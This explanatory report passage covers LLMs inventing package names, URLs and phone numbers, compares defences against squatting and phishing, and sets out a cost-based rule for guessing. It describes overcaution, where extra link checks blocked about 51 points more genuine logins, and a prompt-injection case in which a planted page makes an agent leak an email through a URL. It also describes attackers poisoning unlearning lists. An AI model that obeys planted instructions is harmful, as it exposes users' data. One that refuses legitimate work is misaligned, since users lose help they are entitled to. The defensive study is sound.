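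| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B: invented packages | CodeLlama 7B: invented packages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Self-checking hardly helped CodeLlama, which tended to call every package real. Fine-tuning worked best, but it made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek Coder's score on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises, fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. *PackMonitor*, a later paper (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar loss for DeepSeek Coder (from 72.6% to 45.7%) but a much larger one for CodeLlama (from 18.3% to 4.3%). Few developers would accept either DeepSeek Coder loss in exchange for fewer wrong package names.

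### Restricting the model to known names

PackMonitor prevents a model from writing an unlisted package name in an install command. It uses a list of 706,618 packages from PyPI and starts working when the model writes "pip install" in a code block. From then on, it sets a token's probability to zero if adding that token would produce text that no listed name begins with. If the list held only numpy and numba, the next letter after "num" could only be "p" or "b", and the model could end the name only after completing one of the two.

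Liu and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. PackMonitor reduced the share of invented packages among those the models named from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero. It also brought the rate to zero on requests from the 2024 study, compared with 2.66% and 10.27% for the fine-tuned models. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, adding 0.06 to 0.58 seconds. Building the lookup structure for the whole list takes more than four seconds, so the software does it once and reloads the result in under a tenth of a second. HumanEval scores did not change, as one would expect from a restriction that acts only after an install command.

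A listed name can still be the wrong one. If PackMonitor blocks a package name that a model was about to invent, the model has to write a listed name instead, which may belong to an unrelated package or to a squatter. Liu and colleagues measured whether the names were on the list, not whether the packages suited the task.

A year-old list leaves out every package that squatters have registered since, but also every legitimate package published in that time. Liu and colleagues recommend regular updates, which add both kinds. They tested only install commands in chat answers, so the result does not cover agents or the project files in which developers list the packages a program needs. The check also requires control over how the model chooses its tokens, which customers of commercial chatbots usually don't have.

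### Training a model to drop invented names

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, returned to training and looked for a way to avoid the damage to programming. Their method, adaptive unlearning, runs in a loop. The model answers a request several times, and software looks up each package it names in a saved copy of PyPI's list. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a weighted sum of three penalties:

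$$L = 1.00\,L_{\text{real}} + 1.25\,L_{\text{invented}} + 1.00\,L_{\text{rest}}$$

The first penalty, $L_{\text{real}}$, is high if the model gives a low probability to the listed names it wrote. The second, $L_{\text{invented}}$, is high if the model gives a high probability to the unlisted ones. The third covers all other text and keeps the model's ordinary writing close to what it was. An early version without the third penalty made the model much worse at programming. When a request no longer produces invented names, the model rewords it and the loop continues. Without rewording, 12.7% of the packages in the test were still invented, compared with 3.9% after six rounds of rewording.

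The full method cut the rate from 21.23% to 2.56% in a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and from 27.75% to 6.13% in one with 16 billion. The smaller model's average score on four programming tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger one's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%.

These rates can't be compared with those from the 2024 fine-tuning, because the researchers trained on just 20 requests, picked for producing many invented names. The 40 test requests were two rewordings of each of those 20, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on new tasks. A much simpler method, which only trains the model away from the invented names, reached 7.2% on the smaller model and left its programming score unchanged.

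Unlearning also depends on PyPI's list being free of fake packages. Churilov repeats a warning from the researchers that an attacker could register invented names before the training begins. The list would then include them, the software would label them as real, and the training would make the model more likely to write them. This would probably be rare, since Churilov found that only about 1% of invented names were registered within six months. But an attacker would choose the names that models invent most often, which will also come up most often in the loop. An older copy of the list would exclude recent fakes, but training with it would also teach the model to avoid recent legitimate packages.

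### Seven defences on one test

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, from August 2026, compares seven defences more fairly because it tested them on the same requests. Eight small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each recommended packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four programming languages. The researchers repeated the test with hostile requests, which told the model to install a package that doesn't exist. The table gives the share of recommended packages that were invented, averaged over the eight models.

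| Language | Ordinary: no defence | Ordinary: retrieval | Ordinary: self-checking | Hostile: no defence | Hostile: retrieval | Hostile: self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 11.5% | 19.0% | 73.3% | 37.7% | 53.4% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% | 18.1% | 76.2% | 57.8% | 57.3% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% | 31.9% | 86.3% | 78.3% | 74.6% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 57.1% | 63.3% | 54.3% |

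On ordinary requests, retrieval cut the rate by about half in Python and by two thirds in Ruby and Rust, but in JavaScript it raised the rate for seven of the eight models. One small Gemma model went from 33.7% to 60.9%. The researchers suspect that the index of npm packages, or the way they searched it, caused the increase. A developer considering retrieval would therefore benefit from measuring its effect in each language first.

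On hostile requests, retrieval or self-checking gave the lowest rate of invented packages in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but more than half of the packages were still invented in every language except Python. Self-checking worked best in the models that were better at correcting themselves. It gave Llama 3.1 8B its lowest rate in all four languages, on both kinds of request.

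The other five defences change how the model picks its next token. The simplest always takes the most likely token, and it lowered the average over all languages from 29.7% to 25.6%, the same as self-checking, without any extra lookups. DoLa, which compares the predictions of a model's early and late layers, raised the average to 38.0%. Some of these methods also broke the code. With one of them, 29% of a DeepSeek model's Rust programs had syntax errors.

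Three studies have tested retrieval on DeepSeek Coder 6.7B. The share of invented Python packages fell by about a quarter in the 2024 study and the August 2026 study, and by 31% in the test by Liu and colleagues. This is reasonable evidence that retrieval gives that model a modest improvement in Python. The experiments provide little evidence about the best current models, because they tested only small ones.

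### Detectors that read the package's record

Raj and Sahu built a two-layer detector for models that run on people's own machines. The first layer looks up each package name on PyPI. If the name is missing, it checks a table of 24 known mismatches, such as cv2 and opencv-python, and looks up the corrected name. Names that exist go to the second layer, a classifier that scores the package from ten features, eight taken from the name and two from the registry's record.

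The order of the steps matters for security. The software corrects a name only when the first lookup finds nothing, so if a squatter has registered "cv2", that package is judged on its own record. If the software corrected cv2 to opencv-python before looking it up, it would check the real package's good record instead.

When the detector flags a name, the first model gets one more try, then the larger backup model gets two. Of the 300 requests, 186 passed on the first try, 28 on the second and 14 with the larger model. In total, 228 requests (76%) ended with no flagged names, after up to four attempts each. The answers to the other 72 would come with a warning not to install.

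Raj and Sahu also report that the share of requests on which the first model gave up fell from 79% to 28.7% as they improved the system. Most of the drop came from fixing false alarms, not from better answers. An early version mistook ordinary English words for package names, and one volunteer found that it flagged the "and" in a list of packages as invented.

Two features, the number of maintainers and a link to GitHub, supplied 82% of the classifier's signal. The classifier turned out to be unnecessary, because a one-line rule that flags a package only if it has no maintainers and no link to GitHub did as well. The rule's average F1 was 0.99 and the classifier's was 0.98, though both scores rest on only 2 to 12 fake packages per model. The rule would be easy to defeat, since anyone can add a link to GitHub, and Raj and Sahu did not test it against an attacker trying to evade it. It could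 also keep flagging legitimate new packages for months.

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, from June 2026, describes a detector that gives a probability instead of a yes or no. A name that is missing from PyPI starts at 98%. A recently registered package without a named author starts at 30%, as though reviewers had already checked ten such packages and found three fakes. After reviewers confirm $s$ more fakes and $f$ more false alarms, the probability becomes

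$$\frac{3+s}{10+s+f}$$

Twenty false alarms in a row would bring it down to 10%. A company could then block anything above 90% and send anything between 20% and 90% to a person.

The researchers ran the detector on 1,734 programs, 1,134 for ordinary tasks and 600 for requests that named an obscure or made-up library. The lookup part of the detector flagged 225 programs, including 215 of the 244 that contained an invented name. A plain lookup scored perfectly, but only because the researchers had used the same lookup to decide which names were invented.

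Reading the packages' records added ten flags, all from two packages named in the requests. Both were real, and nobody has shown that either is malicious. At a threshold of 50%, the detector would have let both through. The test therefore shows that the extra check can flag young packages with thin records, which a lookup can't do, but it gives no evidence that the check catches attacks.

### What registries can block

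A registry can protect every user at once by refusing to register a name. PyPI prohibits a list of names and treats names that differ only in capital letters or in hyphens, dots and underscores as the same. These rules blocked more than half of the PyPI names on Churilov's earlier list, leaving only 41 open to registration.

A registry could also prohibit the names that models invent most often. A short list would cover many of the invented names, because models tend to repeat a small group of them. The list would have to change as models change, and it would prevent honest developers from using some sensible names.

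After removing malware, npm puts an empty placeholder under the same name. Installing the placeholder is harmless, but a check that only tests whether a package exists will treat it as real. The placeholder also doesn't protect people who installed the malware before it was found and removed.

Reserved namespaces, such as Ember's on npm, protect names in advance, but only names that have the correct prefix. If a model omits or misspells the prefix, anyone may be able to register the resulting name.

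### Lockfiles, approved lists and waiting periods

Developers can also use a lockfile to limit what their own machines install. It records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a hash of each file, so that later installations fetch the same code. If someone replaces a file, its hash no longer matches and the installation fails. But a lockfile doesn't protect against a bad first choice, so if an agent adds a squatter's package, everyone on the team will install the same malware.

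An approved list admits only packages that somebody has reviewed. It blocks an invented name even if a squatter has registered it, which an existence check can't do. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues called this approach blunt because someone has to keep the list up to date. Developers who have to wait for approval may look for ways around the list. A reviewer can also approve a fake, and an approved package can turn malicious in its next version unless the list approves only specific versions.

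Some package managers can refuse anything published within the last few days or weeks. The delay gives security companies and other users time to find malware. It works less well against a patient attacker, or for a package so obscure that nobody examines it. The two packages that the calibrated detector flagged were about two and five months old, so a one-week delay would not have blocked either. A delay can also hold back an urgent security fix.

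Scanners can compare a project's packages with OSV, a public database of known vulnerabilities and malicious packages. Neither of those two packages had a malware record there. Both may be harmless, but a scanner of this kind can't distinguish a harmless package from a malicious one that nobody has reported.

### Rules for opening links

Software can check an address against a blocklist, but this only protects people from scams that somebody has already reported. The two blocklists used in *Scam2Prompt* lacked more than half of the malicious domains that newer models wrote when tested on its benchmark. A new phishing site isn't on any list when it opens. Blocking by domain also fails on services where anyone can publish, because a list can't block all of google.com to stop one fake login page on Google Sites.

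The opposite approach is to let an agent open only well-known sites. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why this isn't enough. Many trusted sites have links that redirect visitors to other sites, so checking the first domain can miss the real destination. A strict list also produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

Under a rule that OpenAI published in January 2026, software checks whether a link's exact address was already public before an agent opens it automatically. A separate crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, builds an index of addresses it finds on the open web. If the full address is in that index, the agent can open the link automatically. If not, the software directs the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning before the link is opened.

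The rule is meant to stop an agent from leaking private information through the web address itself. Suppose a malicious page contains instructions for an agent to open a web address at example.org that ends with the customer's email address. If the agent opened it, the site's owner could read the email address in the server's records, even if the agent never typed it into a form. But that full web address has probably never appeared on the public web, so the agent can't open it without a warning.

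The same test would stop most invented page addresses, because a crawler can't have recorded a page that never existed. It would not stop a phishing page that the crawler has already visited, or a hacked university website with a scammer's phone number on it. OpenAI says the rule doesn't guarantee a page is trustworthy. The rule also treats some harmless links as unverified, such as a password-reset link made for one user.

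In a separate description of the system, which it calls Safe Url, OpenAI says the software may show the user what information would leave the conversation and ask for confirmation, or block the transfer. Safe Url also covers page visits in OpenAI's browser, Atlas, and searches in its Deep Research tool. The confirmation message shows the user what the agent is about to send, but the user still has to find out who would receive it.

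## What a model should do when it cannot check

A model often can't run any useful check, but the user still expects an answer. The model may have no search tool, the registry may not respond, or the records may not name an owner.

The model can give the identifier plainly, or give it with its source and a warning. It can look the identifier up if it has a tool it hasn't tried. It can ask the user for more information, or decline. It can also describe a safe route, a way to reach the right place that doesn't depend on the model's memory. Several of these options work well together. For example, a model that declines to guess a bank's phone number can tell the customer to use the number on the back of their card.

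A model can usually leave out an identifier that nobody asked for. In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says that a model should omit any detail it is unsure of if the answer doesn't need it. For instance, an explanation of how to change a password is still useful without a guessed link to the login page.

### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a correct identifier is worth $V$ to the user, a wrong one costs $L$, and no answer is worth nothing. If the model is right with probability $p$, giving the identifier is worth $pV-(1-p)L$ on average. That is more than zero only when

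$$p > \frac{L}{L+V}$$

The dollar values in this table are made up for illustration. $L$ is an average over all wrong answers, many of which do little harm.

| Request | $V$ | $L$ | Model must be right more than | Errors it can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's login page | $5 | $2,000 | 99.75% | 1 in 401 |
| An airline's phone number | $20 | $500 | 96.2% | 1 in 26 |
| A package, if nobody holds the wrong name | $10 | $1 | 9.1% | 10 in 11 |
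| A package, if the wrong name contains malware | $10 | $10,000 | 99.90% | 1 in 1,001 |
| Paying an address pasted from an email | $10 | $5,000 | 99.80% | 1 in 501 |

A developer would find it hard to show that a model meets the standard for the bank, because establishing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 401 would take about 1,200 correct answers in a row. Consistent answers are not enough to show that a model is accurate, since Claude Opus 4.5 named the same wrong owner for one repository 100 times out of 100.

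The formula also compares a guess with silence, which is usually too generous to the guess because the model could describe a safe route instead. If the safe route is worth $R$, the guess has to beat that:

$$p > \frac{L+R}{L+V}$$

Suppose referring the customer to the number on their bank card is worth $4 to them, because it solves the problem but takes slightly longer. Guessing a number then gains them at most $1 more, with the same risk of losing $2,000. The guess is worthwhile only if the model is wrong less than once in 2,005 times.

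A warning reduces $L$ if some users act on it. If warnings led users to catch half of all wrong answers, the threshold when there is no safe route would fall from 96.2% to 92.6% for the airline, but only from 99.75% to 99.50% for the bank's address. A warning therefore helps most when the possible loss is moderate, and it can't justify a doubtful guess at a bank's address.

### When a stranger can register the mistake

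The rule treats $L$ as fixed, but a stranger can change it. If a model names the right package 95% of the time and nobody has registered the wrong name, its answer is worth $9.45 on average, using the values in the table. Once a squatter uploads malware under the wrong name, the average falls to minus $490.50, even though the model is just as accurate as before.

One person's wrong guesses are hard for a stranger to predict and exploit. But anyone with an account can ask a public model the same question a thousand times and see which wrong names recur. The formula gives the same score to a model that always makes the same mistake and one whose mistakes are scattered, even though the first is far more useful to a squatter.

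A developer deciding how often a model should guess also has to count the users who will get the same answer after a squatter has registered the name. A calculation based on a single answer omits these users. Including them matters most for domains, packages and account names. It hardly matters for invented wallet addresses, because nobody can register one.

### Four requests

When a customer asks for a bank's login page, a model should direct them to their card or the bank's app, since most customers have one or the other. A model can probably give the right domain for a very large bank, but a login page requires more certainty than that. In the brand test by Chiba and colleagues, even the best model's answers didn't all match the official domains, though some mismatches may have been harmless, for instance if the brand owned a second domain. The model can include the domain it would have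 given if the customer wants to compare it with the one on a bank statement.

A model asked for an airline's phone number should look it up, but take it only from the airline's own website and name the page. If the number appears only in reviews or in a PDF on a university's website, the model should say that it found no number from the airline itself. The booking confirmation and the airline's app are the obvious safe ways to reach the airline, but people often turn to a chatbot or search engine because the official routes have failed, as they had for Marcia Hannon. A travel agent or the airline's airport desk might have helped her. For a company like Swiggy, the model should say that there is no phone line.

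A model can safely name famous packages. For an obscure task, it can describe the kind of package needed and point to the official documentation of the framework the developer is using, or write the code without a package. If a program needs a web address that the model doesn't know, the reserved name example.com is a good placeholder, because the program will fail visibly instead of contacting a stranger's server. An agent has to be stricter than a chatbot, because a "check this name" comment in the code is no protection if the agent installs the package a second later.

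When a user pastes a payment address from an email, the model doesn't have to supply the address from memory. It should ask whether the recipient has confirmed the address in some other way, such as on a call to a number from an old contract. Asking "Is this address correct?" won't help a user who has only the email. Until the recipient has confirmed the address, an agent can copy it exactly and prepare the payment, but it shouldn't send the money.

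How much a confirmation screen helps depends on what it displays. According to OpenAI's release notes (*Mga note ng pag-release*), users of ChatGPT Wallet, introduced in November 2026, review the merchant, items, total and card before approving a purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. A shopper may recognise the merchant's name, and the card's usual protections still cover qualifying disputes. A wallet address of forty hexadecimal digits offers neither a recognisable name nor those protections. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a confirmation request should state who will receive the information and whether the recipient "appears trustworthy". If the wallet address came from an email, an honest request can only state that both are unknown.

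### What developers have published

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec comes close to the decision rule. It wants a model to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change what the user does, and to be more careful when an error could cause serious harm. It ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, even a hedged one. Most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues examined don't rank no answer above a wrong one. But OpenAI's ranking doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next, so it doesn't settle how sure a model should be before it gives a bank's web address.

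The example closest to an opaque identifier is the output of the MD5 hash function. The hash of "hello" is widely published on the web, so a model should give it, and even adding "If I remember correctly" counts as a minor fault. For the hash of "gremlin", the model should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that calculates hashes. Giving a wrong hash breaks the guideline even if the model says "I believe" first. The same approach would suit package names. One difference is that anyone can check a hash by calculating it, but no calculation shows who holds a domain.

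The guidance on uncertainty in OpenAI's Model Spec has no example with a web address, package or support number. It also lists web browsing among the "trusted external sources" that can fill a gap in a model's knowledge, which puts too much trust in web results for support numbers. OpenAI revised the Spec on 18 August 2026 and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*.

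Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to convey exactly as much confidence as it has, and to weigh a possible harm by its probability, severity, reversibility and the number of people affected. Counting the people affected would help account for mistakes repeated across many users, which a calculation for one user misses. They also hold Claude to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do, which fits the advice to leave out unrequested links.

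The passages on honesty and on weighing harms in Anthropic's published guidance contain no rule about identifiers. Anthropic may still have one, because the guidance mentions more specific guidelines, some of which the company may use in training without publishing them widely. One possible subject it lists for these is how to weigh search results that differ in reliability.

The most explicit rule is in the instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. According to a copy on a blog, *Claude Code System Prompt*, the model must "NEVER generate or guess URLs for the user" unless it is confident that the URLs are for help with programming. This exception depends on an address's purpose rather than its accuracy, and it covers some of the riskiest guesses, such as the addresses of new code repositories.

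The same instructions let Claude Code use addresses from the user's messages and local files. This is practical, but an attacker may have written the message, and another model may have written the file. The invented npm name that Charlie Eriksen registered had spread through such files.

Claude's chat app seems to have a stricter rule about searching. According to a copy of its instructions that a user posted online, *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, Claude must search before it answers any factual question about the present-day world, however confident it is. Older versions of Claude couldn't search. In 2024 Anthropic added a line telling Claude that it couldn't open links and should ask the user to paste the content, as Anthropic's Alex Albert explained in a message quoted by Willison. A model can read a page's text once the user pastes it, but the text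 doesn't show who runs the page.

Instructions like these cover only the product they are written for. Anthropic's *System Prompts* contains the instructions for its chat apps and notes that they don't apply to the API, the service other companies use to build on Claude. A bank that builds an assistant through the API would have to write its own rule about guessing addresses.

All these documents describe how developers want models to behave, which may differ from what models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target, and Askell and Carlsmith concede that Claude might not always live up to the constitution.

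### The cost of caution

Declining can also do harm. Someone who asks for a suicide helpline and gets a paragraph about unreliable phone numbers may not ask again. When declining does harm, $R$ is negative in the formula. If it is as bad as giving a wrong number, $R$ equals $-L$ and the threshold drops to zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than declining. General emergency numbers such as 112 and 911 are short and well known and rarely change, so the model mainly needs to know which country the user is in.

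Anthropic gets the crisis contacts shown on Claude.ai from ThroughLine, an organisation that specialises in online crisis support, rather than relying on the model's memory. A small separate model scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If it finds any, a banner offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline, or resources for the user's country. The same design could work for banks and airlines. A maintained record would supply the number, and the model would determine only when to show it.

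Extra caution can stop agents from completing legitimate tasks, and the size of this effect is partly known. When Ahmed and colleagues had users ask Claude Sonnet 5 to check a link first, leaks on phishing links fell by 25 percentage points, but failures on genuine logins rose by about 51 points. Half the links in that test were phishing links. If only one in 1,000 were, the extra caution would block about 2,000 genuine logins for every leak it prevented. With the illustrative values for the bank, it would lose roughly $10,000 worth of logins to save $2,000. Treating every unfamiliar domain as suspicious would have a similar effect, because models already reject many domains that brands own.

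Developers also have a commercial reason to limit warnings, since users dislike them. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Askell and Carlsmith also consider excessive warnings a fault, and write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially" safe. Their complaint is reasonable when a model adds "please verify this number" to every number, because the reader can't tell which numbers are doubtful.

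There is little evidence on whether people heed a chatbot's warnings or check its links. OpenAI's concern that people learn to click through frequent warnings is plausible, but it came without a measurement. Podqi counted how often chatbots warned about risky shops but didn't measure how often shoppers listened. The Virgin Media O2 survey suggests that some users have doubts but no way to resolve them. "Compare this with the number on your card" would probably help them more than "this may be inaccurate". A developer could test that by showing each version to a random half of users and counting how many then check.

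### Who should bear the duty

The most common advice to users is to check for themselves. Podqi's chief executive, Trevor West, told The Verge that it is "always best to verify the source" before entering personal or card details, as Landymore reports. That is good advice for a shopper who has another source, but a traveller who asks for an airline's number often doesn't have one.

It also can't protect people who never used the chatbot. According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, a Spanish engineer received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months after Gemini Flash and ChatGPT gave out his personal number as that of pharmacies and other businesses. He couldn't have prevented this by being careful. $L$ should include his trouble as well as the user's loss.

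Impersonated companies can help a little, such as by keeping the phone numbers on old tickets working. They have more responsibility when the chatbot is their own. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for answers that their chatbots invented. By that reasoning, ExampleCorp would be responsible for a wrong number from its own support bot. The same reasoning doesn't necessarily make OpenAI liable if ChatGPT gives a wrong number for ExampleCorp, because ChatGPT doesn't speak for that company.

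Registries can refuse to register dangerous names, but they don't know which names models invent unless someone tells them, as Churilov told PyPI. GitHub attributes the risk to the models and assistants. Google and OpenAI declined to treat planted phone numbers as security flaws.

The developer should be mainly responsible for mistakes that a model repeats from memory. Before release, it can ask its model the same question thousands of times, find the wrong names that recur, report them to the registry and train the model to stop producing them. Nobody else can do this as easily, and one correction protects every user. The search provider is better placed to deal with planted phone numbers, because it chooses which pages the model reads. (Google is both a developer and a search provider.) When a payment address comes from an email, neither the developer nor the search provider knows whom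 the user meant to pay, so the user has to make the final check by calling the recipient.
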